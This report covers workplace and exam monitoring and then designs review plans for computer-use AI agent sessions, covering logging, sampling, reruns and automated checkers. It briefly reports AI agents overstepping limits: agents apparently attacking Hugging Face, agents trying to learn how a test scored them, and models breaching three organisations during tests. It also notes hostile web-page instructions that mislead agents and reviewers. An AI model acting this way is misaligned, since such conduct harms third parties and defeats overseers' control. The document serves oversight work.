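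After installation, the flagged theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, which suggests that staff needed time to learn that managers could see what they did. Revenue rose by much more, $2,975 a week or about 7%, and tips rose slightly as a share of the bill. Pierce and colleagues think that staff who could no longer steal put more effort into selling to earn tips. The program may also have stopped theft it could not detect.

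Detection, in the sense of managers catching thieves and dismissing them, seems to explain little of the fall in theft, since the same employees stole less and sold more than before. People with a record of flagged theft were more likely to leave, but seldom within two weeks of a report, so most of them probably left voluntarily. The journal version of *Cleaning House* also attributes the improvement mainly to changed behaviour rather than staff turnover. The program detected theft in order to deter it, so the two can't be separated here.

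Pierce and colleagues also note that the economist Gary Becker's theory favours few checks with heavy punishments, and that earlier research found firms seldom do this. One good reason is that the evidence can be doubtful. A company that dismissed people after a single flag would dismiss some honest ones, because a donor may have changed their mind after pledging, or an exam candidate may have looked away to think.

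The chains did not install the program at random. The study relies instead on the supplier's installation team having set the dates to suit its own schedule, which makes a link between the dates and theft unlikely but not impossible. Flagged theft may also have fallen because some thieves switched to methods the program did not search for, though the rise in revenue makes it unlikely that all of them did.

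### Exam scores with and without supervision

Exams offer a different test, because supervision that discourages cheating should lower scores even if nobody gets caught. Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs combined many comparisons of supervised and unsupervised scores in *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments*, and found that unsupervised scores were on average 0.20 standard deviations higher, with a likely range of 0.10 to 0.31. That would put the average unsupervised candidate ahead of about 58% of supervised ones. The gap was smaller on tests whose answers are hard to look up online, which suggests that cheating is a cause.

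Results vary a lot between courses. Speth and Burr (2025), in *Impact of proctored examinations on students' performance*, report that pharmacology students scored higher and took longer without supervision, but they cite a study of an information technology course where only the time differed. A summary on the website 1cademy gives a much larger gap in scores, with averages of 89.4% unsupervised and 74.3% supervised. It calls this a 17-point difference, but the difference is 15 points, which is 17% of the unsupervised average. The unsupervised students also used 41% of the time allowed, against 20% for the supervised students.

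These comparisons do not isolate the effect of recording. Supervision can make candidates nervous or physically stop them from opening their notes, and extra time may be spent on careful thought as well as searching. The comparisons still help explain why an institution might keep software that is bad at catching cheats. A student who doesn't know that Proctorio missed every cheat in the Twente test may decide not to risk it. This deterrent lasts only while students don't know how poorly the software detects cheating. Students who learn that a friend used a phone under the desk and was never challenged are in much the same position as the call handlers who compared their deductions.

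### How close monitoring can backfire

Monitoring also affects people who had no intention of cheating. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 groups of participants from 63 studies and reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link.

| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring | Likely range |
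|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Misconduct at work | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The links with stress and job satisfaction are small. Monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. The studies also found no gain in performance, although improving performance is the usual reason for monitoring. The positive link with misconduct seems to contradict the donation experiment, where fewer visible checks led to more cheating. That link is based on only 11 groups, nearly all outside the laboratory, and on reports from employees or their colleagues. Employers may watch people more closely where misconduct is already common. People who feel distrusted may also feel entitled to take something back, a mechanism that Siegel and colleagues discuss and some of the studies support.

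Feedback makes the harm worse. Monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 when the system gave people feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. For job satisfaction, the figures were −0.31 and −0.10. The donation experiment suggests that checks without feedback don't deter, so an organisation that wants deterrence probably has to accept some of this harm. However, the studies don't show whether feedback about serious misconduct is as stressful as constant feedback about speed.

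*The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) reports more encouraging results from call centres. Outside assessors scored 4,207 calls by 248 call handlers at a financial firm, and the handlers received their results soon afterwards. Each extra day between two assessments was associated with a score 0.04 points lower out of 100. Moving from monthly to daily assessment would correspond to a rise of about 1.2 points, a small gain for thirty times the work. At two other call centres, supervisors who monitored people more often also rated their work more highly, but did not report significantly less misconduct, such as working slowly on purpose. Supervisors might monitor their better staff more, or rate them more kindly, so neither study proves that monitoring improved employees' work.

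Monitoring can also make difficult work worse. In laboratory experiments that Bhave reviews, electronically monitored people tended to do better than unmonitored people on simple tasks, but in one experiment they did worse on a complex task. Monitoring may help a call handler who is reading out a standard notice, but it may not help one who is sorting out a customer's disputed bill.

Some of the harm depends on how the employer uses the system. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive, and that performance did not improve where monitoring had no stated purpose. Ethical Systems' research summary *Workplace Surveillance* reports that monitoring harms job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish, and that staff dislike it more when it is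 unpredictable. Random sampling is unpredictable, so an organisation should at least explain how it picks sessions.

An employer can also reduce the temptation without adding checks. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (Flory, Leibbrandt and List, 2016) reports an experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers by their performance relative to colleagues raised productivity but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage. An unexpected bonus reduced both substantially. This fits the finding that people with a poor opinion of their employer exploited missing checks the most. A bonus that staff come to expect may not work as well.

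### Traders who left the evidence behind

The bank cases are evidence against the view that recording is enough to deter misconduct. Traders left incriminating messages in the archives even though people on trading desks very probably knew that their banks replayed calls to settle disputes. The regulators' notices do not establish what each trader believed about recording.

This isn't surprising under the simple model. A favourable benchmark raised the value of a trader's positions, and presumably the trader's bonus. There was little monitoring and managers let the requests pass, so the chance of getting caught and the expected penalty must both have seemed close to zero. In this model, a recorder changes behaviour only if it changes a trader's estimate of either.

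Another explanation is that some traders, particularly at a bank with no policy on such requests, saw nothing wrong in asking and so had no reason to avoid a recorded line. Checks would not have deterred these traders until someone told them the requests were forbidden. Deterring traders who knew the rule but expected nobody to look would have required checks. The messages alone don't show how many traders were in each group.

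The cases are also a biased sample, because an archive contains messages only from people whom recording failed to deter. It can prove that some people weren't deterred, but it can't rule out that others were. Some people clearly did take recording into account, because regulators later found bank business on private phones. This is a kind of deterrence, though it may only move conversations to where reviewers can't find them. The FSA's prediction that recording would reduce insider trading holds only for people who stay on the recorded line.

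Publicised penalties elsewhere did not stop the misconduct either, since the FCA's findings about currency trading cover conduct after the first LIBOR fines. A currency trader could read about the Barclays fine and conclude that the problem concerned interest rates, or that the bank would pay. In both cases the news would have done little to increase the punishment the trader personally expected.

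### What deterrence needs

Checks deter people only if people can notice them. Call handlers in the donation experiment could do so because a true rate of 10% produced regular deductions for anyone who cheated, and it was obvious when the deductions stopped. An absence of penalties doesn't stand out at ordinary contact-centre rates. Someone who breaks a rule on 2% of calls and receives five random reviews a month will wait about ten months, on average, before a reviewer opens one of the bad calls. The cheapest remedy is to tell people about every review, including those that find nothing wrong. A centre could also ask its staff how many of their calls they think it reviews. If their guesses are much too low, the checks deter less than they should.

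Feedback has to come soon after the act. The donation company called donors within hours and reported the results weekly, and Restaurant Guard also sent weekly reports. But California's bar candidates heard in December about an October exam, and the banks took years. A delay gives dishonest people more time to profit and to see that nothing happens to them, and it weakens the threat most for people with poor impulse control. It also harms honest people, who may not remember what they were doing when the software flagged them.

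The penalty has to matter to the person under review. A modest deduction from a bonus seems to have worked on some call handlers, and the threat of dismissal apparently added little. In the bank cases, the largest penalties fell on the employers, and shareholders paid them. The FCA found no sign that banks used their most severe punishments on staff who broke messaging rules. A small deduction that almost always follows a clear breach is easier to defend than a rare dismissal based on an ambiguous recording, and it does less harm when the reviewer is wrong.

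Deterrence lasts only if reviewers keep finding some faults, because each of its conditions depends on somebody having opened a recording. A low review rate can be enough to deter small, repeated and easily recognised cheating, provided that staff hear about the results. But even when sampling is well publicised, a determined person would accept the risk of being caught for a rare act with a large reward, such as selling a client's secret. An organisation has to search for such acts directly, starting with the people and moments where they would be most profitable.

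## Applying these practices to sessions of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent earns no bonus and has no job to lose, so reviewers have no equivalent of the weekly deductions that seem to have kept call handlers honest. The prospect of review can still influence the people around the agent. An employee who knows that someone samples agent sessions may write clearer instructions, and a developer may test more carefully if customers could leave over what their reviewers find. Even so, reviewing agent sessions has to be justified mainly by the faults it uncovers, which depend first on what the record contains.

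### What the products record

Microsoft's Copilot Studio keeps one of the fullest records of agent sessions. Its computer-use tool became generally available in May 2026, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). For each run, Microsoft stores the agent's reasoning messages and a screenshot of every action. It also lists the websites and desktop programs the agent opened and counts how often it asked a person for help. In Microsoft's example, an agent makes an unexpected update, and the team can't tell whether it misread the screen, clicked the wrong control or met a hidden pop-up. The replay shows them the step where things changed.

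Customers can leave screenshots out of these detailed logs, but the ordinary transcripts include them either way. An administrator who changes the setting to protect privacy may therefore wrongly believe that the images are gone.

Anthropic leaves most of the recording to its customers. Its computer use tool runs on their machines, which hold all the screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic provides sample code for logging each action and tells customers always to review the logs, but their developers have to build the logging themselves. The models that support the current version of the tool omit the text of their reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary. In long sessions, developers often remove old screenshots from the model's input to save money and stay within limits. A developer who saves only the final conversation may therefore keep just the last few images, so the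 log needs its own copy of each screenshot.

Anthropic keeps more of the record for Cowork, its product for office tasks, and Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a text transcript of each session that includes the user's verified identity. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* says Cowork also reports which files it read or changed and whether a person or an automatic rule approved each action. The transcripts don't cover Claude Code on the web or sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, so a firm that uses several of these could wrongly think it captures every session.

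OpenAI's records of agent activity have improved. According to OpenAI, employers' compliance logs for the ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn, showed the conversation but not the agent's individual actions. Screenshots were stored in the user's chat history and were deleted with the chat. For OpenAI's newer workspace agents, which teams build and share, employers can retrieve a trace of every run, according to the *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). The logged events include failed runs, calls to connected apps and changes to the agent's memory, but the overview does not mention screenshots. Nobody can alter the exported log files, and events normally appear in them within 30 minutes.

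Screen images alone would miss part of an agent's work, because steps that go through a connected app never appear on a screen. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use a connected app, a browser or both for a single task, and advises users to prefer the app.

UiPath's agent ScreenPlay takes an instruction in ordinary language and works out the clicks itself. UiPath's *Running and inspecting the execution results* describes a file that combines the instruction, a screenshot of each step, the agent's reasoning and any errors. Boxes on the screenshots show where the agent clicked or typed. Until March 2026, the file stayed on the computer where a developer had run the agent, according to the *ScreenPlay release notes* (2026). It is now also available centrally for finished automations.

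| Product | Record of the agent's steps | Screen images | Kept for | Who at the customer can open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Actions with times and positions, reasoning, sites and programs used | One for each action | Detailed logs 7 days by default, up to forever | The agent's owner, and audit staff if the firm exports the logs |
| UiPath ScreenPlay | Instruction, reasoning, targets, errors | One for each step | A number of days chosen for each project | Staff with access to the central control program |
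| Anthropic's computer use tool | Whatever the developer saves | Whatever the developer saves | The customer decides | The customer decides |
| OpenAI's workspace agents | Messages, app calls, memory changes, failures | None mentioned | According to the firm's ChatGPT settings | Administrators |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | The conversation, in the employer's logs | In the user's chat history | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 90 days | The user |

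According to Microsoft's conference slides, *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*, only the agent's owner can open the screenshots and messages in its history. This is a weakness, because an owner who reviews an agent they set up is in much the same position as a contact centre that picks its own calls for inspection. A firm can avoid this by exporting the logs to an independent reviewer.

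Suppliers can sometimes see the sessions too. OpenAI let a limited number of its staff and contractors open ChatGPT agent content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve its models. According to UiPath's *Data collection*, the company processes screenshots from users of its free community plan to improve ScreenPlay, but uses business customers' data only to provide the service.

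None of the four companies appears to publish how many recorded sessions its customers open. OpenAI's dashboards count runs and users, which measures how much people use an agent but not how much they check it. The records of software robots at two American agencies went almost unread, and there is no obvious reason why agent traces would be read more without someone responsible for them.

### Random samples and repeated faults

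The formulas for random sampling apply to agents without change, but the sample has fewer workers to describe. A call centre that spreads 500 reviews over 100 handlers has only five reviews of each, which is too few to learn much about any one of them. If the same 500 reviews cover sessions by one agent, with one model and one set of instructions, they measure its fault rate ten times as precisely as five reviews measure a handler's.

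The firm needs a separate sample of sessions for each kind of task, because an agent that books travel well may update customer records badly. It also needs a new sample whenever it changes the model or the instructions. OpenAI logs every change to every workspace agent, so the firm can check the log to see when to start one.

The volume of work is a bigger problem. The number of staff limits how many calls a centre can handle, but a firm can run as many agent sessions as it will pay for, some of them on a schedule with no user waiting for the result. If sessions increase tenfold, a random sample of the same size still estimates the fault rate well, but reviewers will find no more faulty sessions than before, even though there are ten times as many.

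Repetition helps to close that gap. Suppose a supplier's website writes 5 April as 04/05 and an agent reads it as 4 May. A software robot would get every such date wrong, but an agent's answers can vary from run to run, so it might get 60% of them wrong. Checking one invoice from that supplier would then have a 60% chance of revealing the fault, and checking three would have a 94% chance.

When a reviewer finds a wrong date in one agent session, the firm can search its records for every session that used the same website. That search could turn up hundreds of faulty sessions, and one change to the instructions might prevent more. A bad phone call, by comparison, gives a supervisor reason to check only that person's other calls. This approach works only if the reviewer identifies what the faulty sessions have in common, which could be a website, a form, a phrase in the instruction or a new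 version of the model.

### Running the task again

An agent can often repeat a task, whereas a customer cannot have the same conversation twice. Repeating a faulty session ten times shows whether the fault was a one-off or happens most of the time. UiPath suggests comparing traces across runs to see how reliable an automation is.

A firm could also rerun every session once and flag those where the two results differ. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 3% of tasks purely by chance, and wrong results are seldom identical. Out of 10,000 sessions, 300 are faulty. The rerun gets 291 of these right and usually goes wrong in a different way in the other nine, so the comparison flags nearly all 300. It also flags 291 of the 9,700 correct sessions, because the rerun goes wrong in those. In total it flags about 590 sessions, with a precision of about 51% and a recall close to 100%, which is far better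 than most flags achieve. However, it misses any fault that the agent repeats every time, because both results are then wrong in the same way.

Rerunning a session also requires a copy of the system as it was before the first run, because repeating the task on the live system could, for example, pay an invoice twice. Websites change between runs, and the second run costs as much as the first. For most firms, rerunning is more useful for investigating known faults than for checking every session.

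### Risky actions, exceptions and flags

Contact centres concentrate their reviews on new staff, and the nearest equivalent for an agent is a new model, a new kind of task or a website it has not used before. Otherwise, it makes more sense to select sessions by how risky the actions are than by how risky the worker is. Agent logs list each action, so a simple rule can select every session in which the agent made a payment, deleted a record or wrote to someone outside the firm. Anthropic's record of how each action was approved would also let a firm review more closely the sessions where an automatic rule approved everything.

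Banks' word lists carry over less well to agent sessions. Searching an agent's reasoning messages for signs that it had gone beyond its instructions might turn up useful leads. But the same model produces both the messages and the actions, so a sensible recorded reason doesn't prove that the action was sensible. A session may also contain no reasoning messages.

Exceptions are the least dependable trigger. When a window is missing, a software robot stops or reports a failure, whereas an agent looks for another way to finish the job. With Anthropic's tool, if one action in a planned series fails, the customer's software skips the rest and returns the error to the model, which makes a new plan. The session can then end normally and look successful even if the new plan was poor.

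An agent's errors remain in the log, so a rule could flag sessions with several failed actions. It could also flag sessions that took far longer than similar ones. Requests for human help are harder to interpret, because an agent that asks may simply be cautious, and the more worrying session may be one where it should have asked but did not.

The same arithmetic applies to automated flags here as in contact centres and exams, but they have an additional weakness when the checking program resembles the agent. A language model that reads the ambiguous date from the same screenshot may make the same mistake and pass the session. Suppose a checking program catches 80% of ordinary faults but only 20% of those caused by misreading a screen. If half of all faults come from misreading, its recall is 50%. Tests with planted faults could miss this weakness, because people tend to plant obvious ones.

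Web pages sometimes contain instructions meant to mislead an agent. Anthropic's software tries to detect them by scanning the screenshots, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* also describes safety checks on every browser action. A separate program that reviews the session afterwards will read the same hostile text and may also be misled.

Using a model from another developer probably reduces the overlap without removing it. Checks that use different evidence are safer. For example, a program can compare the amount in the accounting system with the supplier's statement without any risk of misreading the screen.

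| | Call handler | Software robot | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | Limited by working hours | Limited by the robot's timetable | Limited mainly by cost |
| What one fault suggests | Perhaps others by the same person | The same fault on every similar item | The same fault on many similar items |
| Can a reviewer repeat the work? | No | Yes, in a copy of the system | Yes, in a copy, but results may vary |
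| What happens when a step fails | The person improvises or asks | The robot retries, skips the item or stops | The agent usually tries another way |
| How review changes later work | Coaching, deductions, the threat of a check | A correction to the steps | A change to the instructions, permissions or model |

### How long faults stay hidden

Three incidents in 2026 show how long it can take to notice what an agent did. They were more serious than anything in an ordinary office, and the companies' own systems held the records, but the delays matter when deciding how long to keep a recording.

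Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI did, just as clients sometimes noticed first in the currency cases. The records became useful once OpenAI knew what to look for. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined them and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person nearly eight months to read at a minute each. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how a test scored them.

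The other delays were longer. An incident on 18 June involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health scheme, came to light only in August, six to eleven weeks later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The oldest incident was therefore 91 to 120 days old when Anthropic disclosed it, though the company must have found it somewhat earlier.

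Microsoft's seven-day default for detailed logs would have been too short in all three cases. Even for the Hugging Face attack, a seven-day log would have lost the first day's events by the time OpenAI made the connection. These are only the incidents that were discovered, so the typical delay may be longer.

### The EU's logging duties

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) sets a longer minimum retention period for some systems' logs. Article 12 requires developers to make high-risk AI systems record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help its developer and users monitor it. Under Articles 19 and 26, the developer and the organisation that uses the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

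The EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to monitor it and assign trained people to oversee it. The Act does not require screenshots or set a minimum review rate, so the organisation decides how many sessions to review, as European law also allows for traders' calls.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that files invoices normally wouldn't qualify, but one that screens job applicants could. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes detecting forbidden behaviour during exams and evaluating workers, so the duties may apply to the program that flags an exam candidate or scores a call handler before they apply to most office agents.

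These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most listed uses. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

### A review plan for 10,000 sessions a month

Suppose a firm's agents run 10,000 sessions a month, mostly entering invoices, updating customer records and booking travel, and 100 of those sessions (1%) contain a fault that matters.

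The firm should record the instruction, the versions of the model and the agent's settings, every action and its result, calls to connected apps, and who or what approved each step. It should save a screenshot of every step, with passwords and card fields masked. At 40 screenshots of 300 kilobytes each, a session takes up 12 megabytes, so six months of sessions need about 720 gigabytes. Storing this much is cheap, and the main drawback of keeping the images is the sensitive data they contain. Six months is longer than any of the delays in the 2026 incidents. The firm should restrict access to the images during that time.

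Reviewers check every session that includes a payment above a set limit, a deletion or a change to access rights, although a person should also approve these actions before the agent takes them. They also check the small group of sessions that draw complaints. After each change of model or instructions, they check 60 of the first sessions, which gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 5% of them.

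The random sample comes from all the remaining sessions. If reviewers notice the fault in 60% of the faulty sessions they open, ruling out a 1% fault rate with about 95% confidence takes 500 reviews that find no fault. At 125 reviews a month, that would take four months. A checking program also scans every session. If it catches 60% of faulty sessions and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones, then out of 10,000 sessions with a 1% fault rate it flags 60 faulty sessions and 297 clean ones. Reviewers open about half of these 357 flagged sessions.

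| Reason for review | Reviews a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments above the limit, deletions, changes to access | 100 | 15 | 25 |
| Complaints and disputes | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Sessions just after a change | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Random draw from the rest | 125 | 12 | 25 |
| Flags from the checking program | 180 | 10 | 30 |
| Second reviews and planted faults | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| Tracing a new fault to other sessions | 5 faults | 120 | 10 |
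| Total | | | 120 |

The reviews take about four-fifths of one full-time job and cover nearly 5% of sessions. If each session saves an employee 15 minutes, the agents save 2,500 hours a month and the reviews use about 5% of that. The minutes and fault rates are assumptions, which a firm should replace with its own figures after a month or two. Reviewers should check the result in the invoice or customer system before reading the agent's summary, since people tend to accept a wrong answer when the steps look reasonable.

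On these figures, reviewers find about 18 of the 100 faulty sessions each month among those the program flags. They can find more when many faulty sessions share a cause. If a single cause produces 20 faulty sessions a month and the program flags 60% of them, reviewers have a 98% chance of finding at least one, and can then trace the others.

Random sampling matters most when the program cannot otherwise detect the cause of a fault. Reviewers then have only about a 15% chance each month of opening one of the 20 affected sessions and noticing the fault, so finding it would take nearly seven months on average. Suppose the firm has twelve kinds of task and instead reviews about ten random sessions of each, whatever its volume. If the 20 sessions belong to a kind of task with only 200 sessions a month, the monthly chance rises to 46%. But the firm's overall estimate becomes less precise, because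 the busiest tasks get a smaller share of the reviews.

The firm also needs a rule for when to stop an agent. If the program works as assumed, the 125 random reviews should find a fault about once every three months, and two or more faults in one month would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. If that happens, the firm has good reason to pause the kind of task involved and rerun the faulty sessions in a copy of the system.

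A firm with 1,000 sessions a month would need nearly as many random reviews, roughly one session in eight, to learn as much in the same time. It could wait longer for an answer, or limit its agents to fewer kinds of task and to actions that a person can undo.
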